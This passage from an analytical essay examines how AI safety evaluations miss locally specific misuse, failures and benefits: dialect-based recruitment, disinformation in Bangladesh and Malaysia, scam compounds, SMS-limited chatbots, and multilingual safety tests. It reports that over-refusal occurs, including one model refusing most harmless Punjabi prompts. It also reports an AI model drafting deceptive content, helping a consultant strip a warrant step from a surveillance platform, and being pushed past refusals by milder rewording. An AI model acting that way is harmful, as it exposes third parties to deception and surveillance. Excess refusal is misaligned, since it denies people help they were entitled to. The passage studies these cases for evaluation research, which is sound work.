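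Chatbots may be a harder test of Toyama's theory than telecentres were. A village computer was little use to someone who could not read, but GiveDirectly's recipients in Rwanda could send voice notes, and a chatbot can draft a letter that its user could not have written. Toyama remains doubtful about the larger hopes for AI. *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?* (Hindi, 2026) reports his view that a Stanford study predicting smaller wage gaps relies on "rickety assumptions". Popken and Raman, however, found chatbots beginning to stand in for lawyers and teachers where there were too few, which Toyama's theory suggests they cannot do well. Their interviews did not establish whether people who rely on chatbots in this way win their cases or pass their exams.

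## Which misuses take a local form?

Toyama's argument applies to criminals too. If technology mainly multiplies what people already want and are able to do, AI should speed up old frauds more often than it creates new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) roughly supports this, reporting that the people whose accounts the company banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it.

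An old fraud can still take a form that a tester elsewhere would not think of. It may target an institution that matters only in some countries, or depend on a particular dialect. It may use content that is harmless in one society but dangerous in another because of a social rule. Criminals may also organise the work in a way the tester has never come across.

### Attacks on mobile money

In Britain, Australia and the United States, fraudsters often target elderly people. In Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, mobile-money users are a key target, according to the *Fraud and scams safety report* (2025) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African countries for its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), and 97% of the 36 that replied reported mobile-money fraud. In Ghana, payment service providers accounted for 97% of the fraud cases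 reported in the financial sector in 2025, according to central bank figures in NewsGhana's *Mobile Money Fraud Cases Top 24,000 in Ghana*.

One common method is the SIM swap, in which a fraudster takes over a victim's phone number and, with it, the victim's mobile-money account. Kenya detected more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025. Thieves stole an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets this way, or about $31 a card.

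It is unclear how much AI contributes to mobile-money fraud. INTERPOL describes criminals using AI to build synthetic identities, which mix real and invented personal details, and using those identities to register SIM cards or open accounts. But INTERPOL identifies inconsistent identity checks as the root cause of the fraud, and Tanzania reported 19% fewer attempts after it enforced SIM registration more strictly. As with the cost of calls in Ghana, the most effective remedy may have little to do with how people use AI.

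Police, central banks and phone companies supplied this evidence, not AI providers. Published tests of AI models might cover part of the problem, since a model that refuses to forge an identity card for a French fraudster should also refuse a Kenyan one. But no published test appears to check whether a model will help someone impersonate a mobile-money service, and many of the messages used in that fraud would look like ordinary customer service.

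### A dialect the operator could not speak

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and wanted to recruit informants in Syria. The operator targeted people who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

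Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological effect. Claude declined some requests, including help with covert interrogation, but it helped enough to keep the conversations going for several days.

Anthropic's account draws on the operator's use of Claude, which the people receiving the messages could not see. Its main harm test for Fable 5.1 includes Mandarin Chinese and Arabic but might not cover this case, because the request was in one language and the deception in another. Success also depended on whether the wording would seem natural to a Syrian, and a tester would need Syrian readers to judge that.

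The case also shows that the person behind a local misuse may live elsewhere. Dialect once gave a community some protection against outsiders, who had to find and pay a native speaker before they could deceive anyone. A model that writes good dialect removes much of that protection, so evaluators cannot assume that local forms of misuse come only from local users.

A disinformation campaign in Bangladesh depended on simple stories as much as on the local language. One person in Gaibandha district used 29 Claude accounts and a custom program to produce invented news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The program generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 full stories. The operator wanted the stories kept simple "so even village people understand", and turned them into audio and video for rural viewers who could not read well. Anthropic's main harm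 test covers seven languages, but not Bengali.

### Content that is dangerous in one place

In Pakistan, where blasphemy can carry the death penalty and mobs have killed people over accusations alone, a forged post insulting the Prophet could get the supposed writer killed. In Sweden, the same forgery would probably cause an unpleasant argument. A reviewer who looked only at the words could not tell how dangerous the post was.

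A case from the Central African Republic shows that an accusation can be dangerous in this way. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to write scripts and articles for a local radio station that a Russian mercenary group had founded. At one point the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories with anonymous sources.

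A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a commercial platform that targeted Malaysia's sensitive subjects of race, religion and royalty across all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records. The company also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude balked at one dossier, which it identified as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued.

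Anthropic found several political operations between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6:

| Country targeted | Who ran the operation | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | One person, apparently in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Malaysia | Technology company in Istanbul | Its own detection systems | 2 |
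| Brazil, DR Congo, France and the United States | Advertising agency in France | Its own investigations in the region | 2 |
| Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha | Its own investigations | 3 |
| Central African Republic | Russian speaker in Bangui | Tip from outside researchers | 4 |

The operation with the widest reach had a radio station. The others could produce thousands of texts, but Anthropic found little sign that these attracted attention from real people. The French agency, for example, published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified got almost no response.

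The Kenyan operator asked for batches of exactly 50 posts. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. Anthropic says this fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to push a message. A test could hardly treat praise for an energy minister as harmful in itself. The instruction to make the posts look spontaneous revealed the misuse, and it would be just as suspicious in an American election.

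Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns for Fable 5.1 come fairly close to these cases because they last for a whole conversation. The operator in Istanbul kept going after a refusal, so a test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a success. The tests may still miss a local taboo if the people who write them don't know about it, although the model may know. In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised a defamatory dossier without local help. Researchers can write a country's sensitive subjects into a test, as IndoSafety does for Indonesia.

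### Scam compounds

A scam compound is a building or group of buildings where a gang houses workers who defraud strangers online. Many of the workers are victims themselves, lured by false job offers and then held by debt or force. In 2023 the United Nations estimated that more than 200,000 people were working under duress in such places in Myanmar and Cambodia alone, VOA reported. They come from at least 80 countries and territories, according to NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific*. Scams caused an estimated $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in losses across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand in 2025, according to McPherson's Reuters report on the same UN study. The estimate covers all scams, whether or not they used AI.

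OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one such network, probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for its compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate conversations with victims, and forge passports and legal notices. They may have dealt with hundreds of targets. In their messages, they mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

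They also used ChatGPT to manage the workforce. Some drafted staff announcements, translated messages between colleagues, and kept records of workers' debts, fines and wage deductions. Others made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. A few conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape.

A fraud test would probably include the fake investment expert but would be much less likely to include the wage records. Any employer might ask for help with a table of salary deductions, and the table might not show that the workers cannot leave. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that even the provider may need outside help to recognize what such requests are for.

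Anthropic found the same difficulty in a network of more than 20 dating apps that a studio in China ran for users in the United States. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude-powered characters talked to at least 25,000 people who believed they were meeting other humans. The studio paid real people to handle live video calls. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The deception was in how the studio advertised and charged for the service, which no single conversation revealed.

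Scam compounds are no longer limited to Southeast Asia. Addamah (2026) reports in *Ghana-US operation arrests 130 suspects over alleged $10 million internet fraud* that Ghanaian and American authorities arrested 130 people in October 2026 over scams involving more than $10 million and 89 victims. Some of those arrested had allegedly been trafficked. Of the African countries in INTERPOL's survey, 72% reported scam centres, including 14% that called them only "slightly present" and 25% that called them very or extremely present.

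### Old frauds on several continents

The spread of compounds is one reason to doubt how local these misuses are, and the use of similar tricks in different countries is another. The Cambodian network posed as police and demanded fines for invented crimes. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which reports on arrests in Ghana and Nigeria, describes the kind of organised group that stages fake arrests over video calls. A single test of whether a model will help someone impersonate the police would cover much of both schemes, and could vary the name of the force and the method of payment.

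Romance scams are an old form of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The operation was unusual in combining an automated chatbot with people typing prompts by hand, but that method was not specific to Indonesia.

It is also unclear how much harm AI has added. The headline of INTERPOL's announcement links AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, while OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* presents AI as a cause. A crime might count as linked to AI because the fraudster used a chatbot to correct the spelling. Measuring AI's contribution would require estimating how much the same criminals would have stolen without it.

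INTERPOL reports that losses in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, and that the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams and other automated methods. The average reported loss per victim stayed at about $5,500. This pattern would fit with AI helping criminals reach more people without making each deception more profitable, but better reporting could also produce it. INTERPOL says that many cybercrimes still go unreported.

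Warnings from people close to the problem are not conclusive either. Ghana's police say that AI is making scam messages more convincing, according to Ghana MMA's *Police warn AI is making scam messages more convincing* (2026). In ITWeb Africa's *AI fraud surge hits Africa’s $1.4tn mobile money boom*, the head of Orca Fraud, a fraud-detection company, warns that AI-driven fraud is outpacing older detection systems. Both are well placed to notice a change, but the company also has a commercial interest in the warning.

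On this evidence, most local misuse follows a common scheme with local details. This favours testing the scheme once and then varying the details, which would take far less work than writing new tests for every country. It works less well when the local detail is what makes the content harmful, as with an accusation of blasphemy or militancy, because the tester may not recognise a scheme at all.

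### Beyond the provider's logs

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. They are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but they don't reliably indicate how common it is. A provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people running an operation may use different companies' models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

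When people run models on private machines, no provider has a record of what they do. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks. The platform could write a report on the owner of any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Anthropic could see the platform being built because the consultant used Claude to build it. But the finished platform writes its reports with models on the service's own computers, so the reports never pass through Anthropic's systems, and banning the consultant did not shut the platform down.

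## Which failures depend on local conditions?

The consultant in Mali and the gangs in Cambodia set out to watch or cheat other people, but chatbots can also hurt people when nobody means any harm. Some of these failures could happen anywhere, but others depend on local conditions, so a model that passed its tests in California may still fail in Sierra Leone.

### ChatGPT by text message

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Joseph Levine saw a billboard on a beach in the Gambia inviting people to text a friendly AI. It advertised AfriGPT, a service that the mobile network Africell also offers in Sierra Leone. Customers text a question and receive ChatGPT's answer by text, so they need only a basic phone and no internet connection.

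AfriGPT limits questions and answers to 160 characters each, the usual limit for one text message, and keeps no memory of earlier messages. Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* gives the price of unlimited messages as $0.03 for a day or $0.44 for a month. Even at that price, some people buy a single day every few months and use it heavily. Levine is now studying the service at Oxford University with Johanna Barop.

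Longer answers by text would often be too expensive. About a billion people have phones without internet service, according to the Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI*. An organisation that wants to text them typically pays $5.33 per 100 messages. At that rate, a 1,500-character answer split across ten texts would cost 53 cents, more than a month of AfriGPT costs. Africell can avoid such charges because it owns the network, but most developers can't. Cheaper AI would hardly help them, since the text charge is about 98% of each message's cost.

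### How a short answer can lose its warning

Suppose a parent asks AfriGPT why a child coughs at night, a question one parent asked in Rwanda. A full-length answer might suggest warm drinks and honey, then warn that honey can cause dangerous poisoning in babies under one. It might add that a child struggling to breathe needs to go to a clinic at once.

A text message might say: "A night cough is usually a cold. Give warm drinks and a spoonful of honey at bedtime. Keep the child away from smoke. It should pass in two weeks." That is 146 characters. Adding "No honey under age 1." would bring it to 168, eight over the limit. The model could fit the warning by leaving out the advice about smoke, so the limit does not make dangerous advice unavoidable. But the model has to cut something, and a test of full-length answers cannot show what it will cut.

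AfriGPT's lack of memory makes such a mistake harder to correct. If the parent then texts that the child is eight months old, an ordinary chatbot can connect the baby's age with the honey and warn against it, but AfriGPT would receive only the message about the age. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that people often disclose their circumstances along with a request, but AfriGPT's customers have to fit both into one text.

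No published study has checked whether AfriGPT's answers lose their warnings, so this example shows only how it could happen. The closest evidence is a study from Bangladesh, *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026), which shortened 100 long pieces of farming advice, each containing a dose, to 160 characters. Cutting off the text kept both the dose and the chemical's name in 14 cases. A language model's summaries kept both in 51 cases but included one invented figure, and the researchers' best program kept both in 61. Only 67 of the originals named a chemical that the scoring software recognised, so 67 was probably the highest possible score. Careful shortening therefore worked quite well, but the researchers did not measure whether warnings survived.

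Two other results from Bangladesh are relevant to AfriGPT. A single text in Bengali script holds only 70 characters, less than half as many as one in the Latin alphabet. In 30 of 200 questions, farmers asked for a treatment without naming the crop. Reza and colleagues built their system to ask which crop the farmer meant before giving advice. AfriGPT could ask the same thing, but it would no longer have the original question when the farmer replied "potato".

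Asking for short answers can also make models less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with instructions to answer briefly, and 11 became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Explaining why a claim is false takes space. The test covered only English, French and Spanish, and the models are now old.

Losing some warnings matters little. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that, even in full-length answers, the share of responses to medical questions stating that the chatbot is not a doctor fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A warning also doesn't make bad advice safe. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested how models respond when patients press them to endorse unsafe beliefs, and many of the unsafe answers included a caution but still told the patient how to go ahead.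 Losing the honey warning matters more because the advice is reasonable for a three-year-old but dangerous for a baby.

### What the AfriGPT researchers know so far

The Oxford Internet Institute counts more than 6,000 AfriGPT interactions a day in Sierra Leone. Levine and Barop plan to compare them with the published figures for ChatGPT and Claude, then run randomised trials of the chatbot's effects on learning and skills. Media Matters for Women already teaches AfriGPT in its digital-skills courses in Sierra Leone and will help with the research (*Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026). None of the partners has published results. Africell mentions "striking patterns" in a survey from April 2025 but gives no figures.

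For now, Levine hypothesizes that there will be almost no programming, less use for work, and more questions about farming and school. He expects personal questions to be similar to those elsewhere, because people everywhere have breakups and quarrel with their parents. To protect privacy, the researchers will not link messages from the same customer at first. They could therefore see the honey advice and the message about an eight-month-old without knowing that both went to the same parent.

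The channel can also determine which model people use. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of chatbots for menstrual health, many participants knew My AI, the chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat, but almost none had downloaded a separate AI app. One participant asked My AI about a headache, and it told her to "sleep again". A leading model's score on a medical benchmark is of little use for predicting the advice she will get if she never uses that model.

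### Twelve South Asian languages

Language can cause failures even when there is plenty of room for the answer. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages that together have more than 1.2 billion speakers. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, to test whether models refuse too often.

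The models gave 60,000 answers, and another model, GPT-4o, labelled them. It judged 50.5% safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. These totals hide enormous differences between models, as six of the ten show:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refused | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
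| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, two small models from 2023 and 2024, gave about half of all the unsafe answers. Even the newest of the ten models date from 2025, so the overall rate of 18.7% is a poor guide to today's leading models. The rate is more relevant to people who run old, small models because such models are free and need little computing power. These models can also be too cautious. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

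In the most alarming result from *IndicSafe*, a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict, because a single different label counts as disagreement. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the test itself. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with human reviewers' labels (0.64 out of 1). *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests of this kind can confuse bad grammar with unsafe behaviour. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also limited each answer to 200 tokens (word fragments). Models often need more tokens to say the same thing in a less common script, so some answers in Odia or Kannada may have been ambiguous because they were cut off.

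Some newer results are encouraging. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) found that five openly available models refused every harmful request in every Indian language tested, but the tests were small and the models were not new. Anthropic's main harm test for Fable 5.1 includes only one of the 12 *IndicSafe* languages, Hindi, so there is little public evidence about how the best current models handle harmful requests in the other 11.

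The same five models differed much more on India's digital public services, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payment system. Two handled every scenario properly, and the others scored 60%, 40% and 20%. All the scores are multiples of 20%, so the test may have had as few as five scenarios, and the exact percentages mean little. But a model can clearly refuse a harmful request in Tamil and still give bad guidance about an Indian payment system.

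Specialist vocabulary causes similar problems. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that even in Hindi, which is comparatively well covered, language technology still makes mistakes with terms that are common in farming but rare elsewhere. A test of everyday Hindi could easily miss these mistakes.

Culture can matter separately from language. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews research on 11 cultures. The models in that research passed standard tests for abusive language but gave answers that local reviewers judged insensitive or harmful, including dismissive descriptions of local customs and one-sided accounts of political disputes. Training these small and medium-sized models on local people's judgements greatly reduced the problem without making their answers less useful.

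### When nobody can catch the mistake

When people ask about their health, chatbots usually tell them to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put mental-health questions to 41 models, and 95% of the answers to patients and caregivers included this advice. The advice doesn't help people who have no access to a professional.

Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, according to figures cited by Ireri and colleagues. The World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. In the parts of rural Rwanda where GiveDirectly offered its chatbot, a community health worker may be hours away or not exist, as *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* notes.

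Such shortages are also a reason to introduce AI. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If a clinic has a nurse, the nurse can at least check the tool's suggestions. But many clinics in the region lack reliable electricity, so the tool or the records needed to check it may be unavailable when needed.

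In Ghana, some health chatbots work with no clinician involved. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) describes services from phone networks and health companies that ask about symptoms and recommend what to do. Some patients rely mainly on this recommendation to decide whether to seek care, yet they may not know that it came from a machine. GiveDirectly told its recipients about the chatbot when they enrolled, but one recipient still asked it, "Who are you that you answer me?" Ghana has a national AI strategy and a guide for developers, but nobody can enforce either.

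Ireri and colleagues explain such dangers with a scheme from disaster research. A hazard is a source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is the contact between the two. If AfriGPT left out the honey warning, the incomplete answer would be the hazard. The lack of a nurse who could correct it would be a vulnerability, and the exposure would depend on how many parents of babies asked the question. A test in California might detect the hazard but would not measure the vulnerability or the exposure.

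The main example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. Mass spraying worked in many countries, so the organisers used much the same plan nearly everywhere. It failed in Africa, where health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. The parasite was a hazard in all these places, but the planners paid too little attention to vulnerability and exposure.

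Even a service that works by text message can have a backstop, such as a helpdesk. Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*). It has a helpdesk, and Jacaranda tracks the share of incoming messages that the helpdesk resolves. A helpdesk is easier to run for PROMPTS, which serves mothers through a health programme, than for AfriGPT, whose customers can ask about anything. Clinical trials are needed to test whether the advice is good, since having a helpdesk does not show that it is.

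### How much harm should count as severe?

A lost warning usually endangers one child at a time. Ireri and colleagues are mainly concerned with much larger harms. Their thresholds include thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds within a few weeks, and economic losses of 5% of a country's output.

They argue for the economic threshold by comparing what a $200 billion loss would do to Kenya and Britain. Kenya has about $10 billion in foreign reserves, so it would risk a currency collapse and might need international help for decades. Britain has about $175 billion in reserves, could borrow the rest, and would have insurance for much of the damage. Britain would clearly find it far easier to recover, although paying for a disaster involves more than spending reserves.

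The comparison counts against the AI companies' threshold more than it supports the 5% rule. Five percent of Britain's annual output of about $3.6 trillion is $180 billion, so the same loss would count as severe in both countries. In the United States, where annual output is roughly $30 trillion, the 5% threshold would be about $1.5 trillion. A $500 billion disaster would fall below that but meet the companies' threshold of hundreds of billions. Evaluators could fix this by using whichever threshold is lower.

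A low fixed threshold might cover most of the cases that a threshold of 5% of national output would. Laws in California and New York set their economic thresholds at $1 billion, which is less than 5% of output for any country whose economy is larger than $20 billion. For Kenya, 5% of output is more than six times that amount. The percentage threshold would be lower only for very small economies, such as São Tomé and Príncipe. However, the two laws count damage to property or money, so they might not cover wider losses from a currency collapse.

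The main threshold for deaths doesn't vary with a country's population. A disaster that killed 900 people over several months in São Tomé and Príncipe would fall below it, although the country has fewer than 250,000 people. If economic losses should be measured against the size of the economy, it seems odd not to measure deaths against the population too.

### Must AI be a necessary cause?

Ireri and colleagues also count a risk as a severe AI risk only if the harm would not reach the threshold without AI. They want evaluators to spend limited resources where AI makes the decisive difference. Without this rule, evaluators could attribute almost any disaster to AI if someone involved had used a chatbot.

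But most disasters have several necessary causes. For example, thousands might die in an outbreak because people followed a chatbot's bad advice and clinics lacked the electricity and staff to catch the error. Either better advice or better clinics would have prevented the disaster. The rule shows that AI made a difference, not that changing the AI is the best or cheapest remedy.

The rule also overlooks cases where AI makes an existing disaster worse. If an epidemic would have killed 3,000 people anyway and bad AI advice raised the toll to 8,000, the 5,000 extra deaths would not count as a severe AI risk because the toll would have reached the threshold without AI. It would be better to compare the estimated extra harm with the threshold.

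Finally, the harm must be sudden. Ireri and colleagues would treat 1,000 deaths over a decade as a social effect of AI that needs other methods. This is a reasonable limit on the subject, but it excludes most of the failures that depend on text messages, language or the lack of a nurse. Each of these might hurt a few people a week for years. An evaluator who tested only for severe risks would have no reason to check the honey warning.

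### Are there African forms of misalignment?

Ireri and colleagues think misalignment probably has no distinctly African forms, which supports the case for testing without regard to place. Their reasons are that the mathematics of training is the same everywhere and that African developers use the same basic model designs as everyone else. Data does differ from place to place, but they argue that African data is part of the wider range of human behaviour, which a well-trained model should handle. A model that fails on that data has failed to apply its training to new conditions, which could happen anywhere.

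This is a substantial concession, because a laboratory can create many unfamiliar conditions itself. It could simulate a power cut or test a rare language without sending anyone to Lagos. Ireri and colleagues themselves suggest using leading models to invent African scenarios when real data is scarce.

However, their argument is theoretical and concerns the causes of misalignment rather than how often it happens. A fault can exist in every copy of a model yet appear far more often in some languages than in others. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found signs of this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers measured the internal activity that accompanies a refusal in English. For most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of that activity remained when the harmful request was in one of the African languages. The models seemed to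 represent what the request meant without connecting it to refusal. This evidence concerns the models' internal workings rather than how often they gave harmful answers, but it fits the view that African languages expose a general weakness.

The concession also applies only to misalignment. A model that did exactly what its developers intended would still have only 160 characters to advise a parent about a cough, and the parent might have no nurse to ask.

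Ireri and colleagues write that solving these alignment problems in African settings means solving them for humanity at large. It is less certain that fixes developed elsewhere will work in local settings. In research reviewed by Banerjee and colleagues, factual corrections made to models in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. The researchers used experimental editing methods, so a company that retrains its model might do better, but it would still have to test the correction in Tamil to know whether it worked there.

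## Which benefits do standard evaluations leave out?

When a company withholds a model or has its chatbot refuse a subject, it prevents some harm but also takes away any benefit the answers would have had. That loss is small for people who can ask a doctor or a lawyer instead, and largest for people who would otherwise get no help. An evaluator who counts only the harm may therefore recommend restrictions that leave the second group worse off.

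### What the usual measures cover

HealthBench, a capability benchmark, scores a model's medical answers but does not measure whether patients recover. OpenAI acknowledges a gap between what models can do and how people use them. Its models' HealthBench scores doubled from GPT-4o to the later o3, while clinics were slow to adopt such tools.

Workplace studies come closer to measuring benefit because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), written by the team behind a Kenyan business trial, points out that many of these studies set narrow tasks such as drafting emails. Researchers can time such tasks and grade the results. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernandez Meijide et al., 2026) found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people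 on a set task, although education still affected how well they used it.

If a chatbot saved a mother in Lahore an afternoon by explaining how to get a birth certificate, a productivity study would not record the benefit, because nobody pays her for that work. It would also miss help with planning meals or deciding whether a fever needs a doctor. Yet more than half the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected in each of their four countries were about neither work nor coursework. Evidence on using chatbots to deal with officials is especially limited. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests in *AI for social good* that chatbots could help parents find a school for their child, but it warns that many ideas for AI in education are largely untested.

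### Teachers who seldom search the web

In 2020, only 8% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had internet access. But many teachers use WhatsApp daily, so the consultancy Fab Inc. built them a WhatsApp chatbot, theTeacher.AI. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 queries that 469 teachers and head teachers sent the chatbot between April 2023 and October 2024.

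About 69% of the conversations asked for facts or explanations, which a search engine might also provide. The researchers entered a sample of the queries into Google as if from a phone in Freetown. Loading a web result used 2,499 kilobytes of data on average, while a chatbot answer used 0.80 kilobytes. At local prices, a thousand web results cost $2.41 to load, and a thousand AI answers cost $0.30, including computing. The AI answers would have cost $30.70 in early 2022.

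The difference was even greater for teachers, because nearly all of the $0.30 pays for computing and the chatbot was free to them. The data for a thousand answers would have cost a teacher less than a tenth of a cent.

Only 2.2% of the search results came from websites with Sierra Leone's .sl ending, and 86% came from addresses that the researchers classed as American. This measure of local content is crude because it treats every .com and .org site as American. BYJU'S, an Indian tutoring company, supplied about 4% of the results from a .com address, and a Sierra Leonean site with such an address would also have been counted as American. The local material that did appear was often hard to use. Most of the education ministry's pages were documents formatted for printing, some over a hundred pages long.

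The researchers also asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate answers without knowing where they came from. The teachers reported inaccuracies in 10% of the AI answers and 31% of the web results. The comparison was a little unfair to Google because each rater saw one result picked at random from the top five, while someone searching the web would normally compare several.

Just over half the teachers used the chatbot at least once every 30 days on average. In a smaller survey, a quarter said they searched the web that often for teaching, and 40% had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot. Use fell from 70% of teachers in their first month to about 25% by the seventeenth. These figures are good evidence that some teachers found the chatbot worth using, but nobody tested whether their pupils learned more. Björkegren and colleagues also caution that the teachers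 worked in English and needed training, and that less educated teachers used the chatbot less.

The study provides little evidence about requests beyond teaching because the designers restricted the chatbot to questions about education to control costs and quality. The researchers drew about 110 queries for the rating exercise and discarded three that the chatbot had declined as off-topic. Some teachers evidently tried other subjects, but three refusals are too few to estimate how often. Teachers also had little reason to keep asking once they knew the limits, which their training brochure addressed with a true-or-false question about whether the chatbot could help them make tea.

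### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o, checks the officers' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. An officer must read a red alert before continuing but can then ignore the advice.

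In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool reviewed 5,666 of these visits and found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Every user who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave.

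The patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In the first month, officers who could see the alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than officers who could not. Penda then coached them, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to help, and told each officer how they compared with their peers. Observers in the clinics also found that alerts were arriving too late because responses were slow, which testing before the launch had missed. GPT-4o's score on a medical benchmark would not have revealed either difficulty.

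A stricter trial followed between April and July 2025, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and compared outcomes for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance. The likely effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

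The officers with AI again wrote better notes and treatment plans. Patients, who never saw the tool, were equally satisfied in both groups. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, not counting other costs of running the system, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

Better decisions may have changed outcomes so little because treatment rarely failed in either group. Officers also fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts rated 92% of these alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

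A rare success can therefore matter a lot without showing up in the average. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in a baby. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is believable, but it doesn't show how often the tool helps this much or how often it distracts an officer from something else.

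### One adviser, two results

The Kenyan business trial recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including food sellers and car washes, and ran from May to November 2023. Half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser anything about their business through WhatsApp. The others received an online training guide.

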